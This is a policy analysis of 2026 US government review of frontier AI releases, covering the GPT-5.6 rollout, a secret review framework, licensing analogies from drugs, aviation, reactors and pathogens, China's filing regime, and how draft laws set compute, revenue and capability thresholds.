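OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

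The government cited no legal power for this, and OpenAI called its participation voluntary. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had "shared" the participants with the government. Axios described the same participants as government-approved. According to OpenAI's account in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company sent names and officials gave feedback, which falls somewhere between the other two descriptions. This procedure resembles the joint choice of partners in section 3 of the order, but neither the framework for making that choice nor the threshold for a covered model existed yet.

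The limits went further than the capabilities seem to justify. The preview restricted all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including the middle one, Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model anyone could already use. Even the largest, Sol, had not crossed the "critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, because in tests on two browsers it found flaws and parts of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack. OpenAI reported that all three sizes had improved on a test of exploit-writing, so officials had some reason to look at the smaller models too, but they have not explained why those models needed the same restrictions as Sol.

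Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. In its post, the company objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. Sacks also objected, writing that departing from the hands-off strategy of 2025 would put America's lead in AI at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch.

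The next reports went beyond single models. On 17 July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use the newest frontier models. One said a new government programme called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that this left the future of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

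Gold Eagle appears to be the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order created. The order directs it to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute the fixes, but does not give it any say over who may use a model. If CNBC's source is right, the clearinghouse took on a function that no published document assigns to it. However, the claim about approvals rests on anonymous accounts, and the programme was only days old.

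A White House official, also unnamed, denied it. The official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases, that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with ...".

### A framework nobody outside may read

The agencies met their deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was finished but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had been negotiating with the companies for at least a month. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of those talks on 2 July.

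On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go over the text. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), which is in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the meeting. Only the companies that attended would get the details. Attendees were still discussing whether to meet again, so the text may not have been finished. The National Cyber Director, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the administration's work jointly, with no single official in charge.

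Two people with knowledge of the meeting said that officials would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now. The review therefore leaves out models that cannot be recalled once released. A practical reason is that early access is hard to limit to chosen partners once they hold the weights. But this exemption means that two American companies with equally capable models could face very different delays, depending on whether they publish the weights.

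Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it used to assess models and what had justified the export limits on Anthropic. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, and the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. A start-up can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers, while its biggest competitors have read the framework.

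The framework was still unpublished on 13 October and appears not to have been published since. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress (2026), lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AISI, which depends on developers for access. At the end of September, six companies signed a separate White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

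### Is this licensing?

In an August piece for the Center for American Progress, Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the label fits because the administration's steps, taken together, amounted to deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, which are the decisions a licensing authority makes. He thinks the June directive turned requests into something stronger. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, they did not need to threaten anything, because the company had just watched the government take its main competitor's best models off the market.

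Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. He says it began with Mythos, before the order. His move to OpenAI gives him a stake in the issue, but he had earlier joined Frazier in proposing a period of early government access much like the one in section 3. His complaint about the lack of rules doesn't require him to oppose review.

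Will Rinehart, writing for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, prefers the term "ad hoc licensing regime". He argues that companies remain nominally free to release their models but increasingly must meet secret standards that officials enforce at their discretion. He thinks the Commerce Department strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. Conner is more open to the possibility that the action was legitimate, and wants Congress to give the executive a limited version of the same power. Their agreement on the label is more persuasive because they come from opposite political camps and disagree about how much control the government should have.

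The White House's denial is accurate about the text of the order, which doesn't require developers to ask for anything. But it is much harder to reconcile with what happened in June. The government, not the company, decided when and how widely Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be released, by imposing a licence requirement and later removing it. OpenAI wanted an open launch for GPT-5.6, but instead sent officials a list of customers and launched broadly after they agreed. It would have had little reason to do this if it believed it was free to release the model.

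OpenAI may have had other motives. It wanted a good relationship with the administration and a say in the framework, and it may have thought a short delay would do it little harm. No developer is known to have released a covered model after officials asked it to wait, so a company's ability to refuse has not been clearly tested. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. That is a prediction, but after the events of June, refusing would be risky.

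The label therefore fits the summer of 2026 well, at least for the two companies whose models the government held up. It fits the whole industry less well, because open-weight developers are outside the review for now and the two best-documented cases happened before the framework existed. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework has since made the process more predictable, with fixed deadlines and a clear threshold, or has turned the June improvisations into standing practice.

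The June order gives developers of frontier models fewer protections than ordinary licensing would. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard it has to meet, and it gets a decision with reasons that it can appeal. The order guarantees none of this. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this. Published criteria for choosing partners would let outsiders check, but the White House has not released any.

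## Which existing licensing systems are the proposals modelled on?

Detailed plans for licensing AI models mostly start from four American licensing systems, which cover drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors and dangerous pathogens. The drug system is the best known, and Kevin Hassett referred to it in May 2026 when he said AI models should be proven safe like drugs. Some proposals also draw on self-regulation in finance, or on old controls on encryption and secret research.

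### Drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a new liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI models, opens with this history and compares AI today with the period just before the poisoning.

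The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to object, and if the agency stayed silent the drug could go on sale. The FDA could therefore block a release, but this was not a true licensing system. Congress changed the law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. It gave the FDA 180 days, stopped treating silence as approval, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

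A drug company today starts with laboratory studies of dose and toxicity. It then asks the FDA for consent to test the drug on people, and getting that consent takes up to 30 days. The company usually runs three rounds of trials, each of which can last from a few months to four years, before it applies to sell the drug. The company produces the evidence, and FDA experts then have 6 to 10 months to decide. If they refuse, the company can't sell the drug, but it can gather more evidence and apply again.

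AI proposals borrow from the FDA's approval process the idea that the company must supply evidence, which builds up in stages. They less often copy the FDA's early involvement, since its control begins with the first human trial, years before any sale. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a permit for a developer's own staff to start using a new model.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new aircraft design against a detailed written code. For instance, a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet on take-off must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must stay bright enough for ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design includes a feature the code does not cover, the FAA adds special conditions, as it did with 32 of them for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft.

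The manufacturer and the FAA agree in advance on the requirements and the tests that will show the aircraft meets them. The manufacturer runs the tests, and the FAA reviews the results, repeats some of the tests and has its own pilots fly the aircraft. If the design fails, the manufacturer must change it and test again. Certifying a new airliner usually takes at least five years. The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already approved, as it did with Boeing's 737-9 MAX in January 2024 after a panel blew out in flight.

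The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. This would suit an AI regulator, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. But the arrangement failed badly at Boeing. The company played down new flight-control software in the 737 MAX, and its own employees had approved much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of authorised employees in 2020.

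Salvador calls the FAA's process remarkably successful and points out that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out both MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

### Reactors and pathogens

A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant traditionally needs two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one to build the plant and one to operate it. Because it would be too dangerous to test a reactor by causing a meltdown, the commission relies heavily on the company's analysis of what could go wrong. It also inspects the plant during construction. The commission can refuse an application if the analysis is inadequate. In January 2022 it turned down the start-up Oklo because of gaps in its account of possible accidents, though the company could apply again. Reviews have often taken years, and in May 2025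 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

Mark and Scher see this as a model for accident prevention. An AI developer would have to build in protections, such as keeping the computers that hold the model off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the weights out. The two permits also correspond closely to training a model and releasing it. But the nuclear industry disliked paying for plants that the commission might not let it run, and a newer procedure lets a company apply for both permits at once. An AI developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would have the same complaint.

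Controls on pathogens work differently because officials already know the material is dangerous and don't need to test it. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold listed germs or toxins must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department. Before approving a laboratory, officials inspect it and the FBI checks the people who will have access. An approval lasts at most three years. Officials can deny a person access or withdraw a laboratory's registration, and anyone who knowingly holds a listed germ or toxin without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

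This system is the closest of the four to what happened in 2026. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access programme both treated a capability as dangerous and focused on controlling who could use it. The comparison is weaker on demand, because few organisations have any use for anthrax, while nearly every business could use a frontier model. An AI version would therefore have to vet far more people or keep most of them out.

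### The schemes of 2023 and 2024

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In written answers after a Senate hearing in May, Sam Altman of OpenAI backed "pre-deployment risk assessments" and licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had asked the Senate for a licensing regime a month earlier. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences in a bipartisan framework for an AI law.

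Anderljung and colleagues described what two such licences might require. To get a licence for wide release, a developer would have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, test how reliably it does what its developer and users intend, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine the terms of release. If the developer found no severe risk, it could release the model without extra restrictions. If the results were unclear, it would keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch for new evidence, perhaps for 12 months. If some uses were dangerous and others safe, it might have to check customers' identities, limit retraining and ban certain applications. In the worst cases, the model might not be released.

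The second licence would cover development, since theft and internal use can happen before release. A developer would need adequate security, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper's precedent is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone can fly them, even for research.

The same 2023 paper would count a capability as dangerous only if the model made serious harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that competitors' models could find the same flaws that had led the government to restrict Fable 5. Under that test, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's argument.

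Salvador went further and wrote out a full procedure, based mainly on the FAA's. He imagined a Federal AI Administration that would oversee every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that no model had reached in 2024.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What it needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Its estimate of training compute | Nothing more if the model is below the threshold |
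| Before training | The design, a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities, safety measures and site security | Permission to train |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions, and a plan for the final tests | An agreed list of requirements and a finished model |
| Final testing | Test results, and an argument that they meet each requirement | A certificate that says where and how it may deploy the model |
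| After release | Incident reports and repeat tests | Continued compliance; the regulator can suspend the certificate |

The forecast is the most original part. Developers would have to predict how each intermediate version of a model saved during training would perform. If a version did much better than expected, the developer would have to revise its forecast and possibly strengthen its security. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could halt the run.

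During final testing, the regulator would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, possibly without saying in advance which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model, or ask to deploy it in a more limited setting. The certificate would cover the setting as well as the model, which would have suited Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since they differ only in their filters and customers. The scheme would also have covered Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview, because it treats use by employees as deployment.

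Salvador graded twelve obstacles to his plan and marked five as needing significant further work: secret or unauthorised deployment, writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, the declining usefulness of the compute threshold, and the risk of slowing American developers down.

### China's release gate

China has had a working system for public AI services since 2023, although it mainly checks the content they produce. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a set of interim measures, covers public generative AI services in mainland China and exempts research and internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to include most chatbots.

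Hogue-Spears writes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Article 17 requires companies to complete both steps before they operate publicly, but the official text does not specify when they must do so. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two separate filings. The algorithm filing is due within ten working days after a service starts, while the "go-live" filing for large models works like a licence.

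For the go-live filing, a company assesses its own model and sends the provincial internet regulator a safety report, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and accounts for trying the model with and without its extra filters. If provincial officials are satisfied after reviewing the documents and testing the model, the national regulator does its own review and tests, and issues a number if the model passes. A company that fails at the provincial stage can correct its documents or model and resubmit, while one that fails at the national stage has to file again. Hogue-Spears argues that companies can plan around the system because its requirements are public. That is fair for the content of the requirements, but the Guangzhou guide gives no deadline for either review, so a company can't use it to plan a release date.

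The measures let officials issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Intermediaries can also cut off access. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store cited earlier rules on synthetic media when it removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services without a permit, according to the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

China's filing system shows that a government can run a pre-release check at scale. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had gone through a lighter local registration. These counts don't measure how many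 companies failed, gave up or waited months.

The test would be a poor fit for the dangers that worried US policymakers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that supports the filing system, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously prompt it to produce illegal or "unhealthy" information, and answer all others. The interim measures require services to uphold "socialist core values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 90% pass mark may be workable for a chatbot's political content, but it would be reckless for instructions on making a biological weapon, because one correct answer could be enough.

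Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could add tests of cyber and autonomous abilities to the existing filing without a new law. But the measures apply to services and don't mention publishing weights, so these tests would not automatically cover a Chinese open-weight model that people download and run abroad.

### Do the analogies fit?

A drug company applies to treat a particular illness, so the FDA can weigh the benefit to those patients against the side effects. A frontier model has no such intended use. If it can find flaws in a bank's software, it can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses, but a doctor still decides whether the patient should have it, and most chatbot users have nobody in that role. Salvador's solution of certifying a model for a particular setting would help with hosted models but do little for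 downloaded ones, whose users choose the setting themselves.

Models also change after release in ways that a certified aircraft does not. Anthropic revised one of Fable 5's filters within two days of launch, and Britain's AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview with clearly different abilities under the same name. New software around a model can improve its performance without changing the weights. Salvador would let developers make safety fixes while a model stayed in use, as long as they told the regulator and repeated some tests after significant changes. But a developer that retrained its model before certification would have to repeat much of the testing. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer that discovers a problem late may find it cheaper to ask for a narrower certificate than to fix the model.

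I think the most serious difference is the lack of agreed tests. The FAA can demand a climb gradient of 1.2% because engineers know how to measure it and what happens below it. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model's ability to help with an attack. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no robust and comprehensive set of tests existed. Testing has improved since, but by 2026 even AISI's longest cyber tasks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that neither the government nor outside evaluators are ready to test models at scale before release.

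Good tests also fail if a company cheats. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. An AI developer could give the regulator one model and deploy another. Salvador counts this among the hardest problems for his scheme.

A long review may also be too slow for AI models. In 2024 Salvador could assume that a developer released a new generation every one to two years, and he saved time by having the regulator plan its tests during training. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. If each model had gone through a ten-month review like the FDA's, Anthropic would have had a better one ready long before the regulator finished. A shorter review is possible, and the June executive order allows for up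 to 30 days of government testing, but that leaves little time to devise a test for an unexpected ability.

One reply is that the regulator doesn't need a complete set of standard tests if the developer has to make a safety case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* would have developers set out the evidence for each safety claim, the assumptions behind it and what remains uncertain. Energy and aviation companies already write such cases. Salvador includes a version for requirements too abstract for a single test. The developer would break a broad claim into smaller ones until it could support each with an experiment.

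This helps with new kinds of model, since the argument can change from one to the next while the burden stays on the developer. But the official who reads the argument needs enough expertise to notice when a persuasive case omits the danger that matters most. Boeing's regulator had detailed standards and decades of experience, and still missed what was wrong with the 737 MAX.

Another reply is to test only for a short list of severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A regulator would not have to decide whether a model gives good legal advice or writes fair job advertisements, so the lack of an intended use would matter much less. The review could also be faster. Salvador's scheme would also cover bias and misinformation, which would make it slower and much harder to agree on.

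A short list leaves gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview came with general improvements, not special training. Other abilities could appear the same way before anyone adds them to the list. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect biology to be the next case, and it would be harder to handle. A few weeks of restricted access may give software companies time to fix flaws in their products, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. A licence that only delays a release would therefore not give defenders enough time.

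## Which models would be covered, and how are the tiers drawn?

Even a law aimed at a few severe harms has to specify which companies and models it covers. Six American proposals from the summer of 2026 do this in very different ways. A company earning $2 billion a year from AI would be covered by one draft but not another, and no draft that sets a numerical threshold would cover a small company with a very dangerous model.

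### The drafts of summer 2026

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI calls on Congress to build a national framework on the existing state laws and to add mandatory government tests for "the most capable systems". It gives no threshold for which systems those are.

Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before it is introduced as a bill. It also dealt with schools, layoffs and cybersecurity. In July the two introduced a House bill that deals only with frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte wants it to focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced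 AI*.

In June, Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework, a set of near-term steps against the most serious risks, intended mainly for the federal government. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed binding federal safety standards, enforced by government examiners, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The proposal would deliberately cover only a handful of rich developers. Also in August, Sexton (2026) argued for mandatory vetting before release in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. He would define frontier models by "training volume and capability" but gives no numbers for either.

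Three states have frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

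### Compute plus company size

Nearly all the rules that give numbers combine training compute with some measure of the company's size.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million on training AI models in the past year |
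| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Lower tier: no minimum. Upper tier: more than $500 million a year in revenue |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 FLOP | Lower tier: more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Upper tier: more than $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Lowest tier: no minimum. "Large": more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
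| EU AI Act | Lower tier: at least 10^23 FLOP. Upper tier: at least 10^25, or designation by the European AI Office | No minimum |

Higher tiers carry heavier duties. In the FRONTIER Act, each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, in addition to the three above 10^26. On compute alone, Anthropic's threshold therefore covers about six times as many known models as ARI's.

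Whether a draft joins its conditions with "and" or "or" also affects which laboratories it covers. Anthropic's rule would cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research, trains very large models and sells nothing, because high spending can substitute for revenue. ARI's rule would too, because it considers only spending on training. The FRONTIER Act would keep the same laboratory in the lowest tier regardless of its spending, because both higher tiers also require revenue. That seems like a mistake, given the risks of using models internally.

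The FRONTIER Act's spending figures are also lower than they look, because they cover three years. The $1 billion for a "large" developer averages about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's figure.

Definitions of revenue also differ. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, while California counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would fall into the upper tier. New York originally set its threshold by the cost of compute but later adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

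SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as for the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one long training process into stages. But the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a start-up that lightly retrains someone else's huge open-weight model would probably fall outside the law. The count also excludes the compute that a model such as o1 uses to answer questions.

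In California, a frontier model must also be a *foundation model*, meaning one trained on broad data and designed for general use. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act have the same condition. A model built only to design proteins or only to break into networks could fall outside these laws, whatever its size.

A draft can cover a company without covering all its models. Anthropic defines a covered developer precisely but doesn't define a covered model, so it is unclear whether a large developer would have the same duties for a small model like o1-mini.

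### Three invented developers

Suppose that three companies train general-purpose models, and that their revenue and spending stay the same from year to year.

- Developer A has trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and earns $2 billion a year from AI.
- Developer B has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. It spends $300 million a year on AI research and development, including $150 million on training, and earns $50 million.
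- Developer C is a small company whose only model took 10^24 FLOP but is very good at breaking into computer networks.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ARI's blueprint | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered | Lower tier | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
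| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Upper tier | Upper tier | Lower tier, unless the AI Office designates the model |

Anthropic's rule covers A because A has a model above 10^25 FLOP and revenue above $500 million. It doesn't cover B, whose model is also far above the compute threshold, because B earns a tenth of the required revenue and spends less than a third of the required amount on research. ARI's rule covers B, which passes both of its tests, but not A, whose model would need more than three times as much compute to qualify.

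B also shows how a small change in a developer's finances can change its status under the congressional drafts. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a frontier developer must have had *more than* $50 million in revenue the year before, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. B misses that threshold by one dollar. Under the FRONTIER Act, B's spending totals $900 million over 36 months. Another $34 million a year would take it past $1 billion and make it a "large" developer.

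Supporters of either rule can defend its result. A has many customers, so a dangerous flaw in its model could affect many people, and it can easily afford to comply. B has the larger model and probably the more capable one, although we can't be sure of that from the numbers alone. A legislature that wanted to cover both developers could use Anthropic's compute threshold and let a developer qualify by meeting either group's test of company size.

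C is harder to deal with because no American rule in the table covers it, even though its model may be more dangerous than the other two. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to CSIS, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. The lawmakers who passed it conceded in the text that models from smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that this might need another law.

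Some legislators have tried to cover cheaper models. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered *distilled* models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model prompted this. New York dropped the clause, which would not have covered small models made in other ways. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent more than $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. The bill would cover a big developer's cheap model but not C's.

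### Which dangers count

The drafts mostly agree on the worst dangers but differ in the details.

| Source | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Automated research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes, where it would increase the other three risks | No |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, AI that speeds up AI development | No |
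| ARI | The same four, plus explosives | Yes | Yes | Yes, in AI research | Yes |
| State laws | The same four | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The same four | Yes, including help with a cyber weapon | Yes | No | No |

ARI has the longest American list because it adds large-scale influence operations, especially those run by foreign states. The EU's code of practice for these models goes further and includes risks to fundamental rights. Under ARI's plan, a regulator could add dangers to the list but could not summarily remove one, because Congress would have written the original list into law.

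The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also set a minimum scale of harm. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The laws also list the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft committed by a model without meaningful human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the Great American AI Act draft left out the words "single incident". Under that draft, thousands of small AI-run thefts could have added up to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act restored the words, so each incident would have to reach the minimum by itself.

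California's law covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a skilled criminal used a model to write an exploit and then directed the attack himself, the law would not seem to cover it. Yet the risk of helping human attackers was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. The FRONTIER Act closes most of this gap by adding cyber weapons to its list of weapons.

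Both laws also exclude information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic's argument in June that other companies' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 would not fit this exclusion.

Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, these dangers determine what covered companies have to assess and report, not which models are covered. The rules therefore cover a harmless general-purpose model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP but not C's dangerous model.

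### Capability as the trigger

The obvious way to cover C's model is to test what it can do. Suppose a law covered every model that could take over AISI's simulated company network in at least 3 of 10 attempts. In the spring of 2026, it would have covered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which each succeeded in exactly 3. It would also cover C's model if it did as well, regardless of its compute or C's revenue. The June executive order takes a similar approach with its classified cyber tests.

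Ten attempts are too few for a threshold of three successes. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still reach the threshold about 32% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 40% would miss it about 17% of the time. Hundreds of attempts would mostly solve this but cost more, and the result would still depend on the tools and instructions the testers gave the model.

More attempts don't fix other problems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) mentions contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, and saturation, where models do so well that the test can't tell them apart, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's longest cyber tasks.

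A capability rule is also circular. It covers C only after someone has tested C's model, but C has no duty to test the model until the rule covers C, and a regulator can't test every small model in the world.

A compute threshold avoids this circularity. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability threshold does badly on the first criterion. A compute threshold does well on the first two but less well on the third, because developers often keep their compute figures secret.

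A law could use both compute thresholds and capability tests. Toh and Jain think a large training run should be enough to put a model in a higher tier, but a small one should not keep it out. Tests for dangerous capabilities would then decide which models belong in the top tier. In a licensing law, a fairly low compute threshold could trigger a short set of tests, and the results could trigger the expensive duties. This would spare a large but harmless model most of the burden. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still miss C, and lowering it to 10^24 would require many more companies to run the tests.

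OpenAI's blueprint also mentions capability thresholds above which independent assessors would periodically examine a developer. Under the blueprint, the law would state when a new version of a model needs another government test, so that not every small update would need one.

### Tiers for users

Both kinds of trigger lead to duties for developers. Sexton and the MAIAM paper also propose tiers for the people who use the models.

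Sexton would stage each release, giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the model first. Anthropic did something close to this with Project Glasswing, but Sexton's process would be mandatory. He also wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible, so the defenders' head start would normally end. He leaves open how long the head start should last and who counts as a trusted defender.

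Toh and Jain propose more permanent tiers and want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run them. Anyone could use a Tier 1 model, even anonymously, because it would be a deliberately limited system for learning. Tier 2 would be for research and development, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 would hold the most capable systems, and only vetted organisations would get access, with full records of their use. Developers could publish the weights of Tier 1 models and some Tier 2 models, but never those of Tier 3 models.

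An official would place each system by scoring it from 1 to 3 on four scales and taking the highest score:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

Here *T*_C stands for capability, *T*_A for autonomy, *T*_D for the consequences of failure in the system's field, and *T*_S for its declared purpose and safety record. Autonomy has its own five levels, from a system that only responds to prompts (level 0) to one that can acquire resources or create other agents (level 4). Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3. C's model would probably score 3 on capability, which would put it in Tier 3 even if it scored 1 on everything else. Calling it an educational tool wouldn't lower the tier, because a declared purpose can only raise it.

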